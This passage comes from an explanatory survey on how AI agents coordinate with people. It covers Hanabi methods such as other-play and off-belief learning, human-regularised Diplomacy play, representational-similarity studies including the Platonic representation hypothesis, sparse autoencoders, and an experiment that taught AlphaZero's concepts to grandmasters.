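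Other-play also treats labels as meaningless, though people rely on their meanings to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to a famous landmark because its name means something to both of them. Ignoring such meanings suits partners who share only the rules of the game, but people and language models share many associations.

### Off-belief learning

A year later, much of the same team proposed a method that doesn't require a list of relabellings. In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), an agent interprets every past move as if a random player had made it, but assumes that it and its partner will play well from now on. A random player gives hints for no reason, so the agent takes a hint that a card is green to mean only that the card is green. The agent still has reason to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly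 on the facts.

The researchers illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also quit for a small reward, 1 point for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. Self-play agents use the bulb. Half use "on" for the dog and half for the cat, so with unfamiliar partners they score +10 or −10 and average about zero. In off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the bulb because he interprets Alice's signal as if she had chosen it at random. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and the agents score 5 points with any partner trained in the same way.

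An agent that ignores the reasons for its partner's moves misses a lot of information, so Hu and colleagues repeat the process. The level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, and level 1 agents deliberately give useful hints. If a level 2 agent sees its partner avoid a move that looks good, it infers that the partner has information against that move. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. In theory, each level has exactly one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same conventions.

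The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column is for a bot trained to imitate games that people had played online.

| Agent | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With the imitation bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

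The level 1 agent scores nearly 21 without any conventions, which is remarkable. The later levels add conventions that follow from reasoning about useful hints, which also help with the imitation bot. However, the bot can't adapt as a person would, and the researchers did not test the agents with real people.

Newer results show that agents can score well with others trained by the same method but poorly with outside agents. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports a method whose separately trained agents scored 24.43 with one another but only 11.64 and 4.41 with two outside bots. A level 4 off-belief agent scored 19.70 with the first bot and 5.19 with the second.

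The same experiments tested coding agents built on language models. One based on Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 16.80 with itself and 6.02 with the second outside bot. In a setting based on the first level of the H-Group conventions, a guide written by human players, its score with itself fell to 11.47, but its score with that bot rose to 12.79. A written guide can therefore help a language model work with some partners. However, GPT-5.6 Luna's average score with itself fell from 13.82 without the guide to 1.54 with it.

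### When scores and preferences come apart

People may dislike a partner they score well with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, without telling them which was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, because its designers had optimised it to play with unfamiliar partners.

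The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well. SmartBot uses common human conventions, so experienced players may have recognised what it was doing. With only 29 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores, and neither agent had much opportunity to show its ability. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that human pairs averaged 17 on one Hanabi website.

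In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents with 241 people to find out what people's preferences depend on. A person and agent's joint score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it worked with unrelated agents, and how often it made moves that were plainly good or bad given what it knew, such as discarding a card it knew it could play. The researchers recommend training agents to avoid moves that people would see as irrational, even if the moves are sound.

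In Overcooked, preferences followed scores more closely. People preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which also scored highest. But Strouse and colleagues found that people preferred the agent trained with a human imitator to the one from a mixed population, even though the two agents' deliveries did not differ significantly.

These preferences matter for oversight because people are unlikely to keep using a system that baffles them. But the preferences are only indirect evidence of understanding, since a person can like a predictable partner without knowing why it acts as it does. A strange move may also reflect an idea the person would find useful if someone explained it. Training agents only to please their partners would remove such moves along with the bad ones.

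### Human-regularised play

Another approach lets a system improve on human play while keeping it close to human habits. Researchers at Meta developed it for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the powers of pre-1914 Europe. Nobody can win without help, so a player has to know what the others will understand by a move. The system first learns a human policy h, the probability that a person would choose each action, by imitating recorded games. It also estimates the value Q of each action. It then chooses action a with probability

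π(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(Q(a)/L),

where L is the weight on human habit. This choice gives the highest expected value after subtracting L times the KL divergence of π from h, the same kind of penalty as in language-model training.

Suppose people choose a usual action 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, so h = (0.9, 0.1), and the system estimates that the unusual one is better by one point, so Q = (0, 1). At L = 2, the unusual action gets a weight of 0.1 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.165, against 0.9 for the usual one, so the system chooses it about 15% of the time. This rises to about 45% at L = 0.5 and over 99.9% at L = 0.1.

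*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) reports a 200-game tournament in which 62 people and two versions of an AI agent played Diplomacy without being able to talk. Both versions averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games. Cicero, a related Meta system from the same year, also negotiated in ordinary English, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game in an online league.

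Researchers have since used a similar combination to build artificial stand-ins for human Hanabi players. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes agents that learned to imitate people from over 100,000 games and then improved through reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. Other researchers can use these stand-ins to test new agents inexpensively, but an agent that plays well with them may still play poorly with people.

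Under this formula, human-regularised play can exclude strong moves that people would rarely or never make. If people would choose an action only once in 10,000 times, then at L = 0.5 it has to be worth about 4.6 points more than the alternative before the system chooses it half the time. If people would never choose an action, h = 0 and the system never chooses it, however large its advantage. A high L therefore keeps the system's behaviour familiar by suppressing the kind of move that made AlphaGo famous. A low L allows such moves, but the method does nothing to help people understand them. The penalty also applies only to actions, so a system could make familiar moves for reasons that no person would recognise.

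### Chess engines for weaker partners

A very strong player may leave a partner in situations that the partner can't handle. Hamade and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using two forms of team chess. In one, either the strong or the weak member of the team is chosen at random to make each move. A standard engine may choose a strong move that works only if the next five moves are exact, and its weaker partner may then have to find one of them.

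Standard engines were poor partners for weaker ones. The researchers designed three kinds of engine that take the partner's level into account. All three outperformed a leading engine based on AlphaZero in team chess, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. Working well with a weaker partner is therefore a measurable skill that doesn't automatically come with playing strength.

The partners in these experiments were weaker engines, not people, and the adapted engines did not have to make their play understandable. They could help by avoiding positions their partner would misplay. The hospital's system might similarly help its engineers by proposing only update plans they could repair if something went wrong. That would be valuable, but the engineers might learn nothing about why the system rates a plan as safe.

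### Forming conventions in conversation

People who talk to each other can create conventions as they go. In a common experiment, one person repeatedly describes the same abstract figures so that a partner can pick each one out from several. The first description of a figure may be a whole sentence about someone skating with their arms out, but a few rounds later it is just "the skater". *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found the same pattern when people did the task with text instead of pictures. Over repeated rounds, they succeeded more often, their messages got shorter, and they introduced fewer new words for items they had already discussed.

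Psychologists call such a temporary agreement about how to see and name something a conceptual pact. Language models do not readily form them. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of models that could process images and text. The models often succeeded at the task, but they kept giving long descriptions instead of developing a shorthand with their partner. The set-up may explain part of the difference. Human pairs referred to each figure 3.93 times on average, while the models did so less often and therefore had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions. The study did not pair people with models.

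A more likely reason is that ordinary training gives models no incentive to be brief. Chaabouni and colleagues' artificial speaker also used long messages until the researchers penalised length. Vaduguru and colleagues (2026), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, therefore trained a model in simulated games that rewarded it for being understood and penalised it for longer messages. The model, based on Gemma 3 12B, could not at first describe the abstract figures distinctly, so they trained it on human descriptions. They left out repeated games between people so that it couldn't copy how people shorten their descriptions. After training with both the reward and the penalty, the model used shorter messages with people as a game went on, and they understood it more often. The 2025 study fine-tuned models directly on examples of conventions forming, which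 also made them better at forming conventions.

The test with people is important because Vaduguru and colleagues' model practised with other models, which could have produced the kind of private code that Lazaridou and colleagues found. Shorthand that develops in a conversation with a person is safer, because the person helps to create it and can object if it is unclear. But it can still exclude everyone else. If an engineer and the hospital's system start calling a recurring fault "the Tuesday problem", an inspector who reads their messages a year later won't know what that means, though the inspector can ask the engineer.

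## Measurements comparing the inner representations of models and people

A good score in a game shows that two partners can work together, but they may still group things quite differently. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, for example, nearly always picked the right photograph without sorting photographs as people do. Researchers can look for such differences more directly by comparing how a model and a person arrange the same objects.

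### How to compare two arrangements

Researchers check whether two objects that are similar for a person are also similar for a model. They compare similarities because nobody can match a person's neurons one by one with the numbers inside the model.

For people, a common method is the odd-one-out task. A participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the others, which implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. The answer for a cat, a dog and a candelabra is obvious, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. For a model, researchers take the lists of numbers x and y that the network computes for two objects and calculate their cosine similarity,

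x·y / (|x||y|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The model's odd one out is the object that doesn't belong to the most similar pair.

Suppose that the objects are a wolf, a poodle, a snowmobile and a scooter. A person sorts them mainly by what kind of thing they are. The model sorts them mainly by where they appear in photographs, like the image classifier that attached the label "wolf" to snow. These invented numbers give the similarity of each pair:

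| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and poodle | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Snowmobile and scooter | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Wolf and snowmobile | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Poodle and scooter | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Poodle and snowmobile | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wolf and scooter | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Given the wolf, the poodle and the snowmobile, the person picks the snowmobile as the odd one out and the model picks the poodle. They also disagree about the other three triplets. Representational similarity analysis correlates the person's pairwise similarities between the items with the model's, and here the correlation is only 0.04.

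Nearest-neighbour overlap lists each object's k closest neighbours in both arrangements and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. The same two arrangements can look completely different or identical depending on k. With k = 1, the overlap is zero, because the wolf's nearest neighbour is the poodle for the person but the snowmobile for the model, and the other objects' nearest neighbours also differ. With k = 2, the overlap is 100%, because both of the wolf's lists contain the poodle and the snowmobile, and the other objects' lists match as well.

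### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim based on such measurements comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are approaching the same representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event.

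They derived this convergence for an idealised case. A network learns to tell apart pairs of observations that occurred close together in time and pairs drawn at random. In its best solution, the similarity of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

which measures how much more likely a becomes when b is nearby. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption, then captions occur together exactly as often as the matching pictures do. A network trained on captions and a network trained on pictures will therefore end up with the same similarities. Like the natural latents theorem, the argument relies on both learners having the same statistics to model.

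Huh and colleagues also gave a more general reason to expect convergence: fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it placed nearest to a given caption matched the pictures a vision model placed nearest to the corresponding picture.

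The highest overlap Huh and colleagues measured was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would give about 0.01 with their 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so the models clearly shared something. The researchers left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a major difference.

They also pointed out that developers often want AI systems to resemble people, so convergence towards human-like representations could partly reflect that preference. Their argument covers only systems that do well at many tasks. A system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality, which is a concern if the hospital's planning system learns only from whether updates pass their tests.

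### Re-tests of the hypothesis

Several studies in 2026 found that the evidence for convergence depended heavily on the measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures give wide networks a score above zero even when their representations are unrelated. Deep networks also have more layers to compare, which makes a high score more likely by chance because researchers usually report the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

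They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole table of similarities at once. CKA scores correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart items are.

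Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argued that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a collection of a million items, a vision model might match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the picture's caption to another caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62.

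The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. The models, then, share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. More detailed captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, although better at reasoning and general knowledge, matched vision models no more closely than older ones did.

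A third paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), reached a more favourable conclusion by separating which items are linked from how long the links are. For each model, it connected all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted how many links two models' trees shared. This overlap generally rose with model size, even after the correction for chance, but the trend flattened when the link lengths also had to agree.

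Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of this disagreement to the measures used. Every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links two models shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1. The fall in overlap that Koepke and colleagues reported is at least partly due to the size of the collection, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger one. Gröger and colleagues' correction can also remove a trend when it is applied to the best of many layers. In one family of language models, applying it this way turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, whereas a comparison at a fixed layer kept the sign of the trend. Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question. The evidence for agreement about broad categories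 is stronger.

Some of the similarity does not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between language models with random parameters, compared with 0.612 between trained ones, probably because the networks have similar designs. Among the trained models, the similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input rather than those that lead to the answer.

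Two systems can arrange their representations in the same way but use them differently. For example, two planning systems might place every update plan in the same position relative to the others, and so have identical similarity tables, yet one might choose from the safest plans and the other from the cheapest.

Similarity also doesn't establish what a pattern of activity represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, an old problem in philosophy, to the Platonic hypothesis. If a pattern appears whenever the input shows a wolf, and also when it shows a husky in poor light, it might represent "wolf", making the husky case an error, or it might correctly represent "wolf or badly lit husky". Correlations fit both descriptions, so they can't show which is right. The paper suggests studying how a system uses the pattern in a task.

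### Vision models and human vision

Models could converge on one another without getting any closer to people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared models with people using 1.46 million odd-one-out judgements that 5,301 people made about photographs of everyday objects. Because people don't always agree, a model could match at most about 67% of the judgements, while guessing would match 33%.

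A model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs, had a correlation of only 0.099 with its agreement with people's similarity judgements, and so explained about 1% of the variation in that agreement. The size and design of the network made essentially no difference. The training data and objective mattered much more, and models trained on large, varied collections did best. Muttenthaler and colleagues also improved the agreement with a linear transformation, fitted to some of the human judgements, that reweights and combines the numbers in a model's representation. The improvement carried over to new images, which suggests that the representations often contained the relevant information but weighted it differently than people do.

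Greater accuracy may even make vision models less like primates. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared models with recordings from a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects. As ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, the best models predicted the neurons' responses better, until they explained roughly half of the variation, but beyond that point the predictions got worse. The trend also reversed in a second set of recordings. In that comparison, 111 models (about 30%) classified pictures as well as people and 4 (1%) did better, but one of those four, from 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small model from 2019.

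Linsley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that help to identify the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each model's decision. The closest match accounted for about half of the variation in what people highlighted, and the match worsened as models became more accurate. Some models relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. This is the clearest sign so far that systems can outperform people by using features that people don't use, although people can easily understand what a watermark is.

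In a larger study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared over 600 vision models with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. The models' match to the recordings improved with more training, then levelled off rather than declining. Extra training data helped more than extra parameters.

The two results may differ partly because the researchers analysed their data differently. Linsley and colleagues plotted the match against accuracy and traced the trend among the best-matching models. Gokce and colleagues plotted it against training compute, data and model size, and fitted a curve that cannot rise and then fall. Their scores also depended more on how many brain recordings they used to link a model's activity to the neurons than on anything about the model's training. Differences in how that link was fitted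 could therefore hide or exaggerate differences between models.

Measures of human-likeness can also conflict. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested how well 86 representations predicted people's choices as they learned new categories and values from pictures. Larger models predicted these choices better. But the representations that did well on this test tended to do badly on Linsley and colleagues' measure of whether models and people agree on which parts of a picture matter. A model can therefore resemble people in learning what a picture shows but not in locating the parts that identify it, or the reverse.

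Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that general intelligence cannot be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices, and that AI systems will probably combine superhuman abilities with errors few people would make. If they are right, there is no reason to expect a single answer to whether greater capability brings models closer to people.

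### Language models and human categories

Language models group everyday things much as people do, but they are worse at capturing the structure inside each group. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared over 40 models with classic psychology experiments covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They clustered the items by the models' internal activity and scored how well the clusters matched human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

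People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. They rate an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash, for example. Correlations between the models' representations and these human ratings were mostly below 0.2. Shani and colleagues measured typicality using the numbers a model assigns to a word before it processes any context, so the models might match the ratings better when given a whole sentence.

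In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) instead asked each of 77 open-weight models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They built a map of the objects from each model's answers and compared it with a map built from human judgements.

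Larger models matched people better, with a correlation of 0.45, but size did not significantly improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for other differences between large and small models. The strongest predictor was whether a model had been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open-weight models with much lower scores on a reasoning benchmark. FastText, a far simpler system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also matched people notably well.

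The researchers compared versions of a few model families from before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers brought the models closer to people, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had a smaller effect. This is mildly reassuring, since RLVR is the stage at which people no longer supply the solutions. However, only a few versions were available, and there is little reason to expect a reward for solving mathematics problems to change a model's concept of a banjo. The result is weaker evidence about words such as "proof" or "safe", which a model might learn to use in new ways during RLVR.

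Other comparisons find broad agreement with exceptions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects and summarised the choices of people and of two models using 66 dimensions each. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that a language model's representations predicted many human judgements but diverged on some visual properties, as one might expect of a system that learned from text. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that even the closest model, GPT-4, matched people less well on figurative language than people matched each other.

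The studies of language models disagree about the benefit of size for reasons similar to those in vision. Comparing clusters of internal activity mainly tests whether a model has learned broad categories, which even simple systems can learn from which words occur together. Measures based on answers to questions also test whether a model follows the prompt, which may partly explain why instruction tuning had the largest effect in Studdiford and colleagues' study.

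### Human concepts in a chess transformer

Chess is a more promising place than everyday objects to look for concepts that people lack, because programs play it better than people and its human concepts are well defined. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studies a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that plays at grandmaster level. The model has 270 million parameters and chooses moves without searching through the positions that might follow.

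The researchers picked six human chess concepts in advance, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, a secure advanced square for a knight. For each concept, they trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether a position was an example of it. In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, where 50% is chance.

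The researchers then tested the probes on Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces so that memorised openings don't help. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess lost between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, about 7.6 on average. (The paper's abstract reports a drop of 10–20%, more than its detailed results support.) One type of probe fell from 79.6% to 67.9% for knight outposts but only from 70.6% to 69.2% for control of the centre.

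Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network had memorised patterns instead of learning the principles. The network's play supports this, since it drops from grandmaster strength to closer to amateur level in Chess960. But the probes had also learned from ordinary positions, so part of the drop may be a failure of the probes. New probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, though they had only 40 examples of each concept to learn from.

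They also conclude that the representations which win games diverge from human thinking. This goes beyond the evidence, because they studied one network and did not compare weaker players with stronger ones. The late layers have to produce a move, and by then the network may have already used the information about an outpost and no longer need it in a readable form. The fading of six human concepts also doesn't show that alien concepts replaced them, because the late layers might contain other human concepts that nobody tested for.

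Most research of this kind is limited because the researchers choose the concepts beforehand. For instance, the objects in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study all come from a collection of things with English names. Comparing how models and people represent such objects can reveal that a model groups them strangely, but it is poorly suited to finding concepts in Kim's region M−H, because those concepts have no human names. Lomasov and colleagues adapted one of their three types of probe from earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers looked for the program's own concepts and then taught some of them to grandmasters.

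### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool that looks for concepts in a model without a list prepared in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. If h is the list of numbers that the model computes at some point in a text, the autoencoder finds

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a fixed direction, or candidate feature, and each f is zero or a positive number that gives the feature's strength. A dictionary may have many thousands of features, far more than h has numbers. Training minimises

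|h − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the use of features, so that most stay at zero for any given text, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and label the feature according to what those passages have in common.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that methods of this type assume only a few of a model's concepts apply at any one time. This is plausible for a concept like "wolf", which is irrelevant to most sentences, but less plausible for one like politeness, which every sentence has to some degree.

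The penalty can also produce features that the model doesn't use as units. Suppose a model has one direction for wolves and a perpendicular one for snow, and a text about a wolf in the snow activates both at strength 1. An autoencoder with separate features for the two incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "wolf in snow" feature, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activity at strength √2, for a penalty of only about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room and such texts are common, training may favour the combined feature, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has a special concept for wolves in snow.

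Different dictionaries of features can describe the same activity about equally well. An autoencoder starts from random values, and two training runs on the same model may produce different sets of features. A feature that appears in only one run could be an accident of that run, so it is weaker evidence of a concept in the model than one that recurs across runs.

Researchers also cannot label some features, because they can't see what the passages that activate them most strongly have in common. The share of such features depends on the dictionary and on how strictly researchers label. A label may fit the twenty strongest passages but not hundreds of weaker ones, and people are good at finding a theme in any short list. So although nobody chooses the features beforehand, researchers may still recognise mainly the concepts they already have.

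A concept that only the machine has would most likely appear among the unlabelled features, but these also include artifacts of the method. One test is to switch a feature off and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as in the experiment on Gemma 2 9B that removed features relevant to truth. If the hospital's engineers found an unlabelled feature that reappeared in several runs, and switching it off changed which update plans the system chose, they would have good reason to study it.

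## Experiments in teaching people the concepts a machine has found

If engineers found an unlabelled feature that affected a system's choices, they would still have to learn what it stands for. Chess is a good test of whether people can do this, because a player who has learned something new should find better moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players.

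AlphaZero was trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had shown that many human chess concepts can be read from its network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that only the machine has, which Kim places in the region M−H.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a preferred line of moves and many lines that it rates lower. The researchers assumed that a concept often explains the preference, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. They proceeded as follows:

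1. Collect positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one of them somewhat stronger, disagree about the best move. This favours ideas that the program learned late in training.
2. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ its activity at the same point in a worse line. Find a vector v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, for which v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step. If the plan works by preventing something, reverse the inequality.
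3. Test whether the concept is teachable. Take an early version of AlphaZero that rarely finds the right move in positions that exemplify the concept, train it on some of them, and test it on others.
4. Test whether the concept is novel. Build one set of basic directions from the network's activity on human games and another from its activity on AlphaZero's games. Keep v only if AlphaZero's set always reconstructs it more accurately than an equal number of directions from the human set.
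5. Turn positions that exemplify the concept into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the rest, which leaves about 17 in every 1,000. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so they were not necessarily beyond human understanding. The novelty test compares AlphaZero's games with a sample of human games, so it can't establish that no player ever had the idea. The directions built from AlphaZero's games also had an advantage in this test, because the vectors came from those games.

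In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. Players have long known how to provoke a weak pawn move, but Schut and colleagues think that doing so to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice may be new. They found it hard to state what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and warn that their description may not fully capture the concept.

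### Four grandmasters, before and after

All four players had won world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. The players then studied AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

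| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes that fit these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. A cruder check uses only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

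The study had no control group, so it can't show that the players improved because they had learned these concepts. They may have learned only that the answers tended to be counterintuitive. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that top players look for non-obvious moves anyway. They did include a comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much less from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games than from training on positions chosen for the concept. A second group of grandmasters studying random positions would have provided the same comparison for people.

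The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the later puzzles but chose another, which counted as wrong. It also describes a clear failure with a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material. One player solved a puzzle of this type before the lesson, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in another because the opponent could try to keep the extra material.

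Kim, a co-author, points out that coaches of such players may spend weeks or months teaching them one new thing, so any gain from a few worked examples is impressive. But these players were the people most likely to succeed, and they were learning from a machine that was indisputably better than they were. If the hospital's engineers studied their system's choices in the same way, they might learn to predict which plans it will rate as safe without learning whether those plans are safe.

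### Whether people need new words

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through puzzles, so they didn't have to describe them. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will eventually need words for such concepts. A useful word is specific enough to be informative, general enough to use often, and can be combined with other words. A new word can also guard against wishful thinking. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the unit probably didn't match the human concept exactly. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can have a word for something without understanding it.

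Hewitt and colleagues reply to four opposing views, the first being that scale will close the gap by itself. On this view, models that once could barely produce a coherent paragraph now write poetry and code, so the range of concepts they share with people has grown and might keep growing until it covers them all. Hewitt and colleagues answer that a meaningless change to a prompt can still transform a model's response in ways nobody can explain, and that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, since by definition people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. The second part of this answer confuses abilities with concepts. A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic without having any concept that people lack, and Schut and colleagues list sheer computing power as one possible source of superhuman play. But confidence in scale isn't justified either, because more capable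 models have moved closer to people on some measures of internal activity and further away on others.

Another objection is that people already have enough words, because a long enough description can express any new idea. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be true. They ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house", and note that a short word can be used to form new ones, such as "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but their title makes the stronger claim that people *can't* understand AI with the existing vocabulary. The grandmasters' improvement, if it was real, also suggests that people can begin to learn a concept without a word for it.

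Hewitt and colleagues doubt that it is practical to map all of a large model's circuits and features, as some researchers would prefer. They add that a full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has not been enough to understand its nervous system. To those who want an exact account without any abstraction, they reply that nobody knows which level of detail would count as exact, since even a circuit is an abstraction from the atoms of a chip. They are right that people need some abstraction, but single words may not be the best kind, and any summary may leave out the detail that makes one update plan in a thousand dangerous.

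### Training a new word

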